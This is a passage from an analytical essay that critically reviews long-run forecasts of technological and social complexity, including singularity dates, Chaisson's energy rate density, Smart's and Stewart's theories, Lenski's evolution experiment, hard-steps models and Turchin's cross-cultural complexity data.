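These recent milestones are also the ones that depend most on a single person's judgment. Of the twelve lists by other people, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and its format made the dates too coarse to use. Modis drew up the thirteenth list partly to fill that gap. For the same period, Panov chose the information revolution of 1950 and the end of the communist bloc. The second would naturally seem very important to someone writing in Moscow in 2003, but Modis left it out.

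Starting from the internet in 1995, the formula predicts further milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Modis has added only one, a cluster of AI, big data and social media dated to 2023. Other candidates, such as the 2012 breakthrough in neural networks, would have to be about as important as writing or the Industrial Revolution, and the lists contain no rule for judging importance.

The crowding of recent events may also come from human perception. According to the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, whether we notice a difference depends on its size relative to what is already there. Most people can feel the difference between one kilogram and two, but not between 50 and 51. Similarly, two inventions a century apart may seem like separate events if they are recent, but like one event if they happened a million years ago. People would then choose milestones that are steadily sparser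 further back in time, and the resulting curve would point to a date not long after they made the list.

In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, Korotayev (2020) accepts that this effect can produce a hyperbola but argues that the main cause is a real acceleration. The best evidence for this comes from population data, which don't depend on what anyone finds memorable. The rate of milestones on Panov's list for the human period has a correlation of 0.997 with world population, as we would expect from Kremer's explanation. This is a reasonable answer for the last few thousand years, although both series rise steeply at the end, so a few recent points produce most of the correlation. The correlation can't show whether the earlier part of the pattern, from bacteria to apes, is real.

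If perception were the whole explanation, older lists should point to earlier dates. In 1909 Henry Adams divided history into phases, each lasting the square root of the previous phase's length in years. A mechanical phase of 300 years would lead to an electrical phase of about 17 and then a final one of about four, ending in 1921. That was only twelve years after Adams wrote, as the perception theory predicts, but with different assumptions he got 2025, so his example is inconclusive. A better test would use a fixed rule to extract major events from general histories published in 1800 and 1900, and see whether the singular date moves.

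### Which date, and what would happen on it

The dates vary with the data and even more with the method:

| Data | Who fitted it | Singular date |
|---|---|---|
| World population | Von Foerster and colleagues | 2026 |
| World output | Korotayev and colleagues | 2005 |
| World output | Roodman | 2047 (median) |
| Panov's milestones | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov's milestones | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Modis's milestones | Korotayev | 2029 |

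Panov and Korotayev used the same list but calculated dates 23 years apart. Panov assumed that each phase of history was shorter than the last by a constant factor, about 2.67, and calculated when the phases would shrink to nothing, whereas Korotayev fitted a curve to the rates. Harper (2020), in *Fresh Look at the Global History*, describes a wider range of views in a 2020 book that Korotayev co-edited. One contributor, Graeme Snooks, argues that the long-run trend is exponential, which would mean there is no singular date. Another, Sergey Dobrolyubov, calculates a singularity in the year 3930. Korotayev thinks the close agreement between his date of 2027 and von Foerster's is largely due to coincidence.

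Most of these writers don't expect anything to become infinite. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found no reason to expect technology to speed up enormously around 2029, and read the date as a turning point after which change slows down. This reading draws on an analogy with population, which stopped following its hyperbolic curve several decades before the singular date and began to level off. It is a sensible reading, but a much weaker forecast. The formula implies that the acceleration can't continue past 2029, but the prediction of a slowdown after that depends on the analogy.

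More recently, Korotayev has used the same dates very differently. In *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity* (2025), Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev give a probability close to one that AI will reach human level between 2027 and 2029, because those years coincide with the singular dates. That coincidence isn't a good reason to expect human-level AI soon, though there may be good ones. If the same date can mark either the start of a long slowdown or the arrival of machines that transform human evolution, we would learn little about the curve from either outcome.

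Modis expected a slowdown from the start. In 2002 he fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to his complexity values, using each milestone's position in the sequence instead of its year. The logistic curve fitted better, but not decisively, with 70% confidence against 30%. It implied that complexity had grown fastest around 1990 and that milestones would become rarer. Modis also concluded from the curve's symmetry that the universe is about halfway through its life, but 28 data points are weak evidence for that claim.

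In an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) notes that none of the milestones the exponential curve predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 appeared. The logistic curve predicted the next milestone for about 2033. By Modis's later dating, AI arrived in 2023, ten years before the logistic date and fifteen years after the first exponential one, so the logistic curve was closer.

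In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) fits a new logistic curve to 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. The curve puts the peak of complexity at about the present and the next milestone at around 2050. That milestone, perhaps a combination of bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, should add less complexity than AI did, and later milestones should add even less.

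The data show no decline so far. The last four gaps between these milestones are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and none of the thirteen gaps is longer than the one before it. The peak comes from choosing to fit a logistic curve. Its date has moved from about 1990 in the first article to the early 2020s in the latest, much as the fitted turning point kept moving in Sandberg and colleagues' simulated epidemic. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* accepts that Modis's original data could equally be the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity.

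Modis's second argument is based on population. By his fit, the number of people added to the world each year peaked in 1997, and complexity should peak about 25 years later, when the babies of that year are old enough to contribute. Kremer's explanation is similar, but in it progress depends on the total number of people rather than the number added each year. A population that grows more slowly still has more potential inventors every year, so slower growth alone shouldn't make innovation decline. Modis cites Hanson in support, but Hanson's argument is about a shrinking population, and the world's population is still rising.

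The new forecast can at least be tested fairly soon. If something comparable to the internet or AI arrives in the 2030s, the latest curve will have been too pessimistic, as the first one was. The test would be fair only if people agreed beforehand on what counts as comparable.

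## Theories that place technology in the evolution of the universe

Modis had no separate way of measuring complexity, so he inferred it from the gaps between milestones. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson has proposed such a measure, based on energy. Chaisson, Smart and the evolutionary theorist John Stewart all treat technology as the latest part of a trend much older than humanity. If they are right, forecasters can use billions of years of data instead of a few decades.

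### Energy per gram

Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, defines a system's energy rate density as the energy that passes through each gram of it per second. The Sun gives off about 4×10³³ ergs per second and has a mass of about 2×10³³ grams, so its energy rate density is

4×10³³ erg/s ÷ 2×10³³ g = 2 erg/s/g

An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule, so the Sun gives off 0.0002 watts per kilogram. It is bright only because it is so big. A 70-kilogram adult gives off about 130 watts, or almost 2 watts per kilogram, which is nearly 10,000 times the Sun's rate.

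| System | Age (billion years) | Energy rate density (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 12 | 0.5 |
| Sun | 5 | 2 |
| Earth's air, oceans and surface | 4 | 75 |
| Plants | 3 | 900 |
| Animals | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| Human society | 0 | 500,000 |

Chaisson explains this with the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that organised things decay unless energy flows through them. A star that stops fusing hydrogen collapses, and an animal that stops eating dies. More elaborate systems need a larger energy flow for their size, and Chaisson thinks a kind of natural selection favours the ones that can handle it. Too much energy also destroys a system, so he expects each kind of system to have a best range of energy flow rather than to tend towards a maximum.

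*A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (Chaisson, 2012) finds that machines continue the pattern. It puts energy rate density at about 10,000 erg/s/g for early steam engines, 220,000 for the Daimler petrol engine of 1899, about a million for the Wright brothers' engine of 1903 and 82 million for the F-35 fighter jet.

Computers fit much less well. ENIAC, a room-sized machine from the 1940s, has an energy rate density of 64,000, and a laptop from around 2010 has 280,000, which is only about two doublings in 65 years. These numbers don't support Chaisson's claim that this growth parallels Moore's law, which he gives as a doubling every 18 months, and may even be the reason for it. The Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s has a value of 320,000, higher than the laptop's, although the laptop is far faster. Energy rate density reflects almost none of the 400-billion-fold growth in computing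 power that Nordhaus found between 1940 and 2001.

Chaisson puts the human brain at 150,000, about half the laptop's value, and says that this makes the laptop arguably more complex but not smarter. To forecast technological intelligence from this number, one would therefore also need to know how complexity relates to the problems a machine can solve, and the history of computers suggests that the two are only weakly related.

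### Does it measure complexity?

In *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric*, Solis (2023) objects that Chaisson has no independent measure of complexity to check his results against. Solis, a doctor, compares this to inventing a test for heart attacks and then counting whatever it detects as a heart attack, which would make the test perfect by definition. In his 2001 book *Cosmic Evolution*, Chaisson gave a Pentium II chip a value of 10¹¹, hundreds of thousands of times that of the brain. He concluded that the chip was more complex, though most people would have concluded that the measure was flawed.

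The rankings of living things are equally odd. Solis points out that by Chaisson's figures the gut bacterium *E. coli* can reach a million erg/s/g and a common soil bacterium ten million, while the average plant has 900 and a person riding a bicycle about 200,000 at most. Chaisson expects the Sun to reach about 2,000 near the end of its life, which would make it more complex than the average plant. Galaxies score lower than the Sun, even though they contain stars like it as well as planets, gas clouds and black holes.

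Chaisson anticipated some of these objections. He expects exceptions, and says that the overall trend matters more than any single value. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, Chaisson (2014) also argues that other measures do worse. If we measured complexity by the number of genes, for example, an apple, with 57,000, would rank as more complex than a human, with 22,300. This is a good argument against counting genes, but it doesn't show that energy rate density is a good measure of complexity. Maximillian Barnett, writing in the Journal of Big History, notes that researchers have proposed more than 40 ways to measure complexity without agreeing on one. The exceptions also matter more for forecasting than for history. A few bacteria with unusual values don't change the broad difference between stars and animals, but forecasts about machines depend on the top of the scale, where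 the rankings are most doubtful.

Solis's other main objection is that Chaisson's argument concerns free energy, the energy that can do useful work, while most of his figures count all the energy a system uses, including what it wastes as heat. Suppose two engines weigh the same and each deliver 100 kilowatts. If one is 25% efficient and the other 50%, the first consumes 400 kilowatts and the second 200, so the less efficient engine gets twice the score. Likewise, a 9-watt LED lamp scores much lower than the 60-watt bulb it replaces, although it has more parts, including a chip. Chaisson could fix this by counting only useful energy, but that would require deciding which energy is useful in a star.

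The results also depend on what counts as part of the system. To get 500,000 erg/s/g for human society, Chaisson divides the 18 trillion watts that people use by the mass of their bodies, leaving out buildings, roads and machines. He justifies this by saying that the flow of energy through the human social network is what matters. But his plant mass includes dead wood, which makes up much of a tree and serves it roughly as a building serves a city, and forests account for about 90% of that mass. Elhacham and colleagues estimated in 2020 that everything people have built weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Dividing 19 trillion watts by that mass gives about 170 erg/s/g, which would put society below plants.

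Even the direction of the trend depends on which mass is counted. *What can we learn from a master plot of energy rate* (van Duin, 2024) includes buildings because societies can't work without them, and finds that society's energy rate density has been falling because the mass of what people build has grown faster than their energy use. The problem is milder for computer chips. Van Duin's figures for one Intel processor are 260 million erg/s/g for the whole component and about 6 billion for the silicon alone.

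### What Chaisson's trend predicts

Chaisson says he is sceptical of forecasting, and that his data aren't reliable enough to show whether machines will overtake people. In a comment printed with Chaisson's chapter, Modis calls the measure the best attempt he has seen to quantify complexity, but wishes Chaisson had made at least an educated guess. Modis himself guesses that growth is about to slow, because the values for machines already seem to be levelling off. Chaisson accepts that the values for individual kinds of system often level off.

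He does predict a direction, though. It seems inevitable to him that new forms of complexity will eventually supplant humanity as the most complex system known. In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, Chaisson (2014) also expects energy use per person to keep rising for as long as human culture evolves. Trends in the richest countries are evidence against this. In the United States, energy use per person peaked in the 1970s and has since fallen by about a fifth, according to the US Energy Information Administration. By Chaisson's measure, American society became simpler while it adopted personal computers, the internet and AI.

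The figures don't grow at a steady rate either. Chaisson gives 40,000 erg/s/g for hunter-gatherers 300,000 years ago, 100,000 for farmers 10,000 years ago, 500,000 for industrial societies 200 years ago and 2 million for today's most energy-intensive countries. The doubling time is about 220,000 years over the first interval, 4,200 over the second and 100 over the last. These data give a forecaster little basis for choosing whether to extend the last rate, assume that the doubling time will keep shortening, or follow Modis and assume that growth is about to slow.

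Van Duin's data suggest a possible ceiling on Chaisson's scale. Stable systems, from animals to rockets to quasars, mostly stay below about a billion erg/s/g, and the systems far above that are things like bombs and exploding stars. This is probably because a system that can't get rid of heat fast enough melts or bursts. The F-35 is already at about a twelfth of this level, and some small parts of machines are above it. So machines may have little room left to rise on this scale, even if they could still become much more capable.

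Chaisson reaches a date in only one calculation, which is also about heat. Nearly all the energy people use ends up warming their surroundings. To warm the Earth by 3°C, people would have to release about 4,800 trillion watts, roughly 250 times what they use now. That is eight doublings, which would take about 280 years if the use of non-renewable energy grew by 2% a year. Chaisson is estimating when the trend would become intolerable if it continued, without predicting that it will, and offers the estimate as a reason to switch to solar power, which adds almost no extra heat.

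### Smart's developing universe

Smart looks at computation instead of energy use. He argues that the most complex systems of each era need less and less space, time, energy and matter per computation, and calls this STEM compression after the initials. A more efficient chip counts as progress on this view, but may score lower on Chaisson's measure. The evidence from computers is strong. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found in 2011 that the number of calculations a computer could do with a given amount of electricity had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s. The evidence for the billions of years before that is much weaker, because there is no agreed way to count the computations that a galaxy or a bacterium performs.

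Smart's theory is unusual for its explanation, which compares the universe to a developing embryo. He takes the name "evo devo" from evolutionary developmental biology, the study of how embryos develop and how that development evolves. An embryo develops predictably because it inherits genes that worked for its ancestors. If the universe also develops, it needs an ancestor and something to inherit from it.

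Smart draws on the physicist Lee Smolin, who proposed in the 1990s that each black hole produces a new universe with slightly different physical constants. Universes with many black holes would have many descendants, so after enough generations most universes would have constants that favour black holes. In *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2012), Smart adds intelligence to this cycle by suggesting that advanced civilisations keep moving to denser and more efficient computers until they end up in something like a black hole, where they may help to produce the next universe. Intelligence would then be part of how universes reproduce, and it would appear on suitable planets about as reliably as teeth appear in children.

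Smart's "95/5 rule" is a rough guess that 95% of change is unpredictable experiment and 5% follows a developmental path. He bases it partly on biology, where a small and very stable set of genes directs how a body forms. But it isn't clear what these are percentages of, because the history of technology doesn't divide into a fixed number of changes that would correspond to the fixed number of genes in a body.

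If the rule is right, forecasters have reason to distrust most smooth trends. Suppose a forecaster is following 100 trends, of which five are developmental and certain to continue for fifty years. The other 95 depend on circumstances, and one in ten of them continues anyway. After fifty years, 14 or 15 trends will still be going, and about two-thirds of them will not be developmental. A long, smooth record is therefore weak evidence that a trend is developmental. The rule also makes the theory hard to test, because successful forecasts can be assigned to the 5% and failed ones to the 95% after the fact. To prevent this, Smart would have to list the developmental trends before the results are known.

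Smart counts intelligence and interdependence among five goals that he thinks complex systems pursue, along with innovation, immunity and sustainability. If the theory is right, both should keep rising even after wars, crashes and bans, because some group somewhere will resume the work. Machines' capacity for autonomy should rise too, since they can become denser and faster than brains and would take over more of their own design. How much people will permit machines to do seems unpredictable. The theory would support a forecast of direction and perhaps a rough rate for the efficiency of computing, but not of when a particular ability will appear or what kind of machine will have it.

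Finding an old civilisation that had spread across a galaxy and was using the light of billions of its stars would count against Smart's claim that mature civilisations turn inward. He allows for a few exceptions, but many such galaxies would be hard to reconcile with his theory. Astronomers have found no civilisations so far, as Smart would expect. This is weak support, because we would also see nothing if intelligent life were extremely rare, and Smart would then be wrong to treat it as a normal stage of the universe's development.

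Smolin's part of the theory has already been tested. He argued that if the constants favour black holes, neutron stars should collapse into black holes fairly easily, and in 2006 he put the maximum mass of a neutron star at about 1.6 times that of the Sun. Astronomers have since measured several at about twice the Sun's mass. This counts against the original prediction, though estimates of the limit are uncertain enough that the broader idea may survive. Smart could also drop the reproduction of universes and keep the trend in computing, but he would then lose his reason for calling the trend developmental rather than just another smooth curve.

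### Stewart and the growth of cooperation

In *The Direction of Evolution* (2014), Stewart argues that living things keep combining into larger cooperative groups, a process that doesn't need other universes. Simple cells combined to form complex cells, complex cells formed animals and plants, and some animals formed societies. Human groups have since grown from bands to nations. Stewart expects the process to lead to a single global organisation that includes people, other living things and technology.

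Cooperation benefits individuals because a group can do things that its members can't do alone, but cheating often benefits them more. Suppose ten individuals can each spend one unit of effort to produce three units of food, which all ten share equally. If everyone contributes, each has a net gain of two. If one stops contributing, the group produces 27 units instead of 30. The cheat gets 2.7 without spending any effort, while each of the others has a net gain of 1.7. Because cheats gain more, they spread until cooperation collapses.

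Stewart's solution is a manager, which is anything powerful enough to control the group and take a share of what it produces. In the example, a fine of more than 0.7 makes contributing the better choice. The manager benefits from imposing the fine because a more productive group gives it more to take. Rulers who tax and punish are a human example, and Stewart argues that genetic material plays a similar role in a cell. A controlled group can act as a single unit, and the same problem and solution can then occur among groups.

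The theory covers interdependence most fully, and implies that it should rise as each new level forms. Intelligence should rise too, since Stewart thinks evolution also gets better at finding improvements. The theory suggests that a system could gain autonomy while its parts lose it. The cells in a body, for example, have far less independence than free-living bacteria, though the body can do much more than any of them. Similarly, if machines became part of a global organisation, the system as a whole could need less human direction while rules and fines restricted each machine more tightly. A forecaster who measured only what individual machines were allowed to do could mistake this for an overall decline in autonomy.

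In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould gave a general reason to doubt that such trends have a cause of their own. He pointed out that life began about as simple as it could be, so it could only spread towards greater complexity. If 1,000 lineages start at the minimum level of complexity and move up or down a step at random, but can't go below the minimum, then after 100 rounds a typical lineage will be about seven steps up and the most complex will be more than 30. After 400 rounds, the most complex will be more than 60 steps up. The maximum keeps rising even though the steps are random. Most lineages stay fairly simple, just as most living things on Earth are still single cells.

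Random spread doesn't explain why human societies have grown faster over time. Random steps alone would give a trend that slows down, as in the example, where the record took four times as long to double. Stewart expects groups to grow because larger ones can gain from cooperation in ways that smaller ones can't. But the record size of a cooperative group would probably have risen even without this advantage, so the rise is not much evidence for his mechanism.

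The last step raises a different problem, because a global organisation would have no rivals. Armies, tax systems and markets spread partly because the societies that had them defeated or absorbed those that didn't. Richard Dawkins made a similar objection in 1982 to the idea that the Earth regulates itself like an organism, arguing that natural selection would need a population of competing planets. A world government that became corrupt or stagnant could last a long time because no competitor would be there to replace it.

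In *The Meaning of Life in a Developing Universe* (2010), Stewart argues that evolution moves along its path on its own only up to a certain point. After that, it continues only if intelligent organisms understand the process and choose to advance it. This is more plausible than saying that world cooperation is inevitable, but it makes the theory's forecast conditional on people deciding to bring it about.

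Stewart gives no rate, but the anthropologist Robert Carneiro tried to find one for political units. In 1978 he estimated that the world had about 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, most of them villages, and projected a single world state by around 2300. There are about 200 states today. If the number has halved at a constant rate since 1000 BC, it has done so about every 260 years, and it would take another seven or eight halvings, until around the year 4000, to reach a single state. The number has clearly fallen over three thousand years, but two reasonable ways of extending the trend give dates 1,700 years apart. The number of independent states has also roughly tripled since 1945, as empires broke up. Those states joined the United Nations and trade with one another far more than before, which could count as greater cooperation, but we would need to know in advance whether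 cooperation means fewer governments or more treaties.

### Stages seen only once

The best forecast in any of these theories is about the Sun. Chaisson gives its energy rate density as 1 when it formed, 2 now, 4 in about 6 billion years, 120 when it is a red giant and about 2,000 near the end of its life. This forecast covers direction, rate, date and form over billions of years, and there is good reason to trust its outline because astronomers can see similar stars at every stage of life. Forecasts about technology lack this kind of evidence, since nobody has seen another technological civilisation at any stage.

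We have only one history to study, so even a perfect sequence of stages is weak evidence that those stages had to happen. Some of the order is guaranteed, since animal societies require animals and electronic computers require electricity. But a stage can be necessary for the next one without making it likely. Suppose that getting from the first cell to a technological civilisation took ten steps, and each had only a 10% chance of happening on a suitable planet. One planet in ten billion would complete them all. A civilisation that looked back over its own planet's history would still find ten successes in a row, because no civilisation would exist on a planet where any step had failed.

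This also weakens one of Smart's arguments. He notes that complexity on Earth has kept accelerating through asteroid strikes and mass extinctions, and takes this as a sign that a developmental process is correcting for accidents. But if a catastrophe had prevented intelligent life, no one would be here to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010 and showed that it can make people underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. Survivors would see a history of recovery even if the process had no resilience, so that history gives little assurance that technology would recover from a disaster in the next century.

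## What repeated histories show about contingency and convergence

We can't tell from a single history whether its stages had to happen, but some processes have occurred more than once. Biologists can grow many separate populations of the same bacteria, and people in the Americas and Eurasia built societies for thousands of years without contact with each other. If a process is developmental, it should pass through similar stages each time.

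### Gould, Conway Morris and the tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the "tape of life" to some distant point and letting it run again. He doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve even in a million replays. Blount, Lenski and Losos note in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018) that Gould described two different experiments. In one, the replay starts from the same conditions, so any difference comes from chance events along the way. In the other, a small detail is changed at the start. Forecasters face both sources of uncertainty, because nobody knows the present in full detail and chance events lie ahead.

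The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris replied in *Life's Solution* (2003) that evolution can take many paths but leads to few outcomes. His evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits. Eyes that form images evolved perhaps 40 times, and sabre teeth at least five times. The usual explanation is that physics allows only a few good solutions to a problem, so natural selection produces them repeatedly.

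A list of convergent cases doesn't show how often convergence happens, however, because it leaves out the failures. Blount and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many lineages could have used sabre teeth but never evolved them. There are also animals with no counterpart elsewhere, such as elephants, chameleons, octopuses and humans. New Zealand had no native land mammals except bats, and its wildlife came to include kiwis, flightless parrots and moas, giant birds that browsed on shrubs much as deer do. Whether moas count as a case of convergence depends on how narrowly the outcome is defined, since they were large browsing animals but not deer.

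Gould and Conway Morris could therefore both be right. Gould's claim is about a particular species, and a replay of evolution that didn't produce humans might still produce some other animal that makes tools and talks.

### Lenski's twelve populations

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, his laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the staff freeze a sample, which they can later revive.

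By 2018 the populations had passed 65,000 generations. All twelve had evolved to grow much faster than their ancestor, and their cells had become larger. They were very similar in growth but less similar genetically. Many of the useful mutations were in the same genes, though rarely at the same place in the gene.

Only one population began eating the citrate in its liquid. The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria normally eat, and about twelve times as much citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take in when oxygen is present. Blount (2011) reports in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli* that the population's flask turned unusually cloudy in January 2003. The laboratory suspected contamination, discarded the population and restarted it from a sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the flask was cloudy again,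 because some of the bacteria were eating the citrate.

The ability to eat citrate probably needed either one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any flask at any time, or earlier mutations that only this population had acquired. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) tested these explanations by replaying the population's evolution from different frozen samples. If a single rare mutation was enough, early samples should have produced citrate eaters as readily as late ones. No citrate eaters appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, and the ability re-evolved only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later. At least one earlier mutation had made the ability more likely to evolve, though this was still rare.

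A later study, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018), found that the value of eating citrate changed as the bacteria evolved. The ability would have helped the ancestor slightly, but bacteria with better mutations for using glucose would have outcompeted any citrate eater. Those glucose mutations then made the ability harmful. It became useful again only after further changes, some of which seem to have helped the bacteria live on acetate, a waste product of their own growth.

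The experiment is strong evidence that history can matter even when the environment stays the same. It is much weaker evidence of how often history matters, because one success in twelve is compatible with a true chance anywhere from 0.2% to 38%. The chance also depends on the environment, since other biologists have obtained citrate eaters through long, intense selection. Directed research on a technology may similarly produce something that undirected tinkering would take much longer to find.

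Populations with different histories can also converge. Lenski's group took bacteria from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations and moved them to a different sugar, maltose. At first the populations differed greatly in how well they grew on it, but most of that difference had disappeared after another 1,000 generations. Across many such experiments, Blount and colleagues find that closely related populations tend to evolve in similar ways, and that convergence becomes less likely the longer lineages have been apart. Human societies are all very closely related by this standard, with the same brains, hands and needs, so convergence between them is weak support for Smart's claim that intelligence develops reliably throughout the universe.

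### Did intelligent life need improbable steps?

We know of no other lineage with humanlike intelligence to compare ourselves with, but the physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of our arrival is evidence of how long such intelligence usually takes to evolve. Humans appeared when Earth was about 5 billion years old, and the Sun's lifetime is about 10 billion years. Carter saw no reason why evolving intelligence should take about as long as a star lasts. If it usually took much less time, we should find ourselves on a much younger planet. He concluded that it usually takes far longer than a star's lifetime, so most planets never produce intelligence and the few that do tend to produce it late.

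Carter attributed the delay to "hard steps", events that life needs to pass through but that are unlikely to happen in the time available. If there are n of them, the chance of completing them all by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. On planets that finish before the deadline T, the average finishing time is then

T × n/(n + 1)

With one hard step, intelligence arrives on average halfway through a planet's habitable period, which fits Carter's figures. More recent models suggest that Earth will stop supporting complex life in 1 to 1.9 billion years, so we would have arrived 70 to 80% of the way through. That corresponds to two to four hard steps, but an estimate from one planet is very rough.

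Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps at all. The usual candidates are the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of humans. Biologists treat them as improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give three other ways this could come about:

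- Other lineages may have made the same step and died out. The amoeba *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestor of plants. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died a billion years ago, we would probably never have found out.
- The first lineage to make the step may have occupied all the space for it, leaving nothing for a latecomer to live on.
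- The step may have destroyed the conditions that made it possible. Life probably began without oxygen in the air, and then photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen.

They attribute our late arrival to how long Earth took to become habitable for animals like us. They don't claim that they have disproved Carter's model or that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends hard steps partly because they explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. Astronomers have searched too little of the sky and too few of the possible signals for this to be a good argument. The model also predicts that hard steps will be spread fairly evenly through time, and the gaps between the five candidates differ by only a factor of two or three. But the people who chose the candidates already knew the dates, and a slowly changing environment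 could produce similar spacing. Evidence that life began separately on Mars would remove only one of the five candidates.

The dispute matters for technology because an invention can also prevent its own reinvention. Once people can buy a telephone, nobody has a reason to invent one from scratch. The fact that something was invented only once is therefore little evidence that its invention was unlikely.

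### Simultaneous inventions

Two people sometimes invent the same thing independently. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), including calculus, which Newton and Leibniz developed separately, and natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace both proposed. They argued that inventions come when a culture has the necessary parts, regardless of which individuals are alive at the time.

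In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton thought that most discoveries with one discoverer would have had more if other researchers had not stopped when they read about the first result. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four.

A few years later, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that chance could produce similar numbers. Suppose 1,000 people each reach blindfolded for one of 1,000 ripe apples. On average, 184 apples will have two hands on them, 61 will have three and 15 will have four, close to Merton's counts. But 368 apples will have one hand on them, and another 368 will have none. So simultaneous discoveries can be common even when people miss more than a third of what they could have discovered at the time. Somebody may make the missed discoveries later, so the model is a stronger objection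 to predicting when a discovery will come than to predicting that it will come eventually.

Simultaneous inventors are also not very independent of each other. Bell and Gray both worked on sending several telegraph messages along one wire and could draw on the same decades of electrical research. They resemble two flasks of Lenski's bacteria restarted from generation 30,000, after the helpful mutations had happened. Their near-tie is good evidence that somebody would soon have invented the telephone given what people knew in 1876, but it doesn't show that people were bound to have that knowledge by then, or at all.

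### Farming, cities and writing in two worlds

The best replays that start earlier come from societies that had no contact with each other. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin and colleagues, 2020) describes how people independently developed farming villages in about a dozen regions of the Old and New Worlds, with cities following in many of them. At least three regions also invented writing: western Eurasia, East Asia and Mesoamerica (central Mexico to Central America).

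Twelve independent origins of farming are weaker evidence for a developmental process than they appear, because the regions probably shared a trigger. Modern humans had lived for most of 300,000 years without farming, and then took it up in many places within several thousand years of the end of the last Ice Age. A warmer and steadier climate probably made farming practical in all of them. We don't know whether people would have farmed so widely if the Ice Age had continued.

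A historian who knew everything about Eurasia up to 1500 would have been right to guess that Europeans would find farmers, cities, kings, priests, taxes, calendars and monumental buildings in the Americas. Guessing dates would have been much harder. Mesopotamians were writing by about 3200 BC, while the oldest writing in Mesoamerica dates from the first millennium BC, at least 2,000 years later.

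The historian would also have expected several things that were missing. People in Mesoamerica made small wheeled figures but had no carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. Nobody in the Americas smelted iron. The Incas ruled around ten million people without writing in the ordinary sense, keeping records on knotted cords called khipus. Someone who predicted that a large empire would need written records would have been right that it needed records but wrong about their form.

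Industrialisation can't be tested this way. It began in Britain and spread around the world within two centuries, so no other society had time to industrialise on its own. As with the hard steps, we can't tell whether a second start was unlikely or the first one prevented it.

### One dimension of social complexity

Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, compared societies more systematically. They chose 30 places, three in each of ten world regions, and listed every independent political unit that controlled each place at 100-year intervals, from the beginning of farming to just before industrialisation. This gave them 414 societies. They recorded 51 facts about each, such as whether it had professional soldiers or courts, and combined these into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the largest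 city, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, types of literature and money.

They then used principal component analysis to find the single combination of characteristics that captures the most variation between societies. This combination captured 77% of the variation, compared with about 11% if the nine characteristics had been unrelated. If every pair of characteristics had the same correlation r, the share would be (1 + 8r)/9, so 77% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.74. Societies with large populations therefore also tend to have officials, roads, written records and coins.

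To check whether this pattern was the same everywhere, Turchin and colleagues left out one world region at a time and fitted a model to the others. They then used the model to predict each characteristic of the missing societies from that society's other characteristics. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The median score was 0.91 for North America and 0.74 for South America, even though people there had long been separate from Eurasia, but only 0.08 for Southeast Asia. The scores for the Americas come from just 16 societies, and one characteristic in South America scored far below zero.

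The statistician Andrew Gelman (2017), in *Can’t keep up with the flood of gobbledygook*, thought this kind of analysis was worth trying but complained that prestigious journals reward big claims. In 2018, Tosh, Ferguson and Seoighe suggested that population density could form a second dimension, and criticised how the study filled in missing data, about 18% of the total. Currie, Turchin and colleagues, in *Reply to Tosh et al*, answered that a small, simple society can be dense if it lives beside a rich fishery, and that the main result held under different ways of filling the gaps. The reply about density is reasonable, but it also shows that the single dimension depends partly on which features count as complexity, and three of the nine characteristics directly measure size.

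A related study used the same databank to test whether belief in moralising gods came before or after complex societies. Beheim, Shariff and colleagues (2019) showed that its result depended on how it treated missing data, and the team that published it retracted it in 2021. The objection applies less to the study of complexity, which repeatedly estimated missing values instead of treating them as evidence of absence. But it is a reason to be careful with any conclusion about which feature came first.

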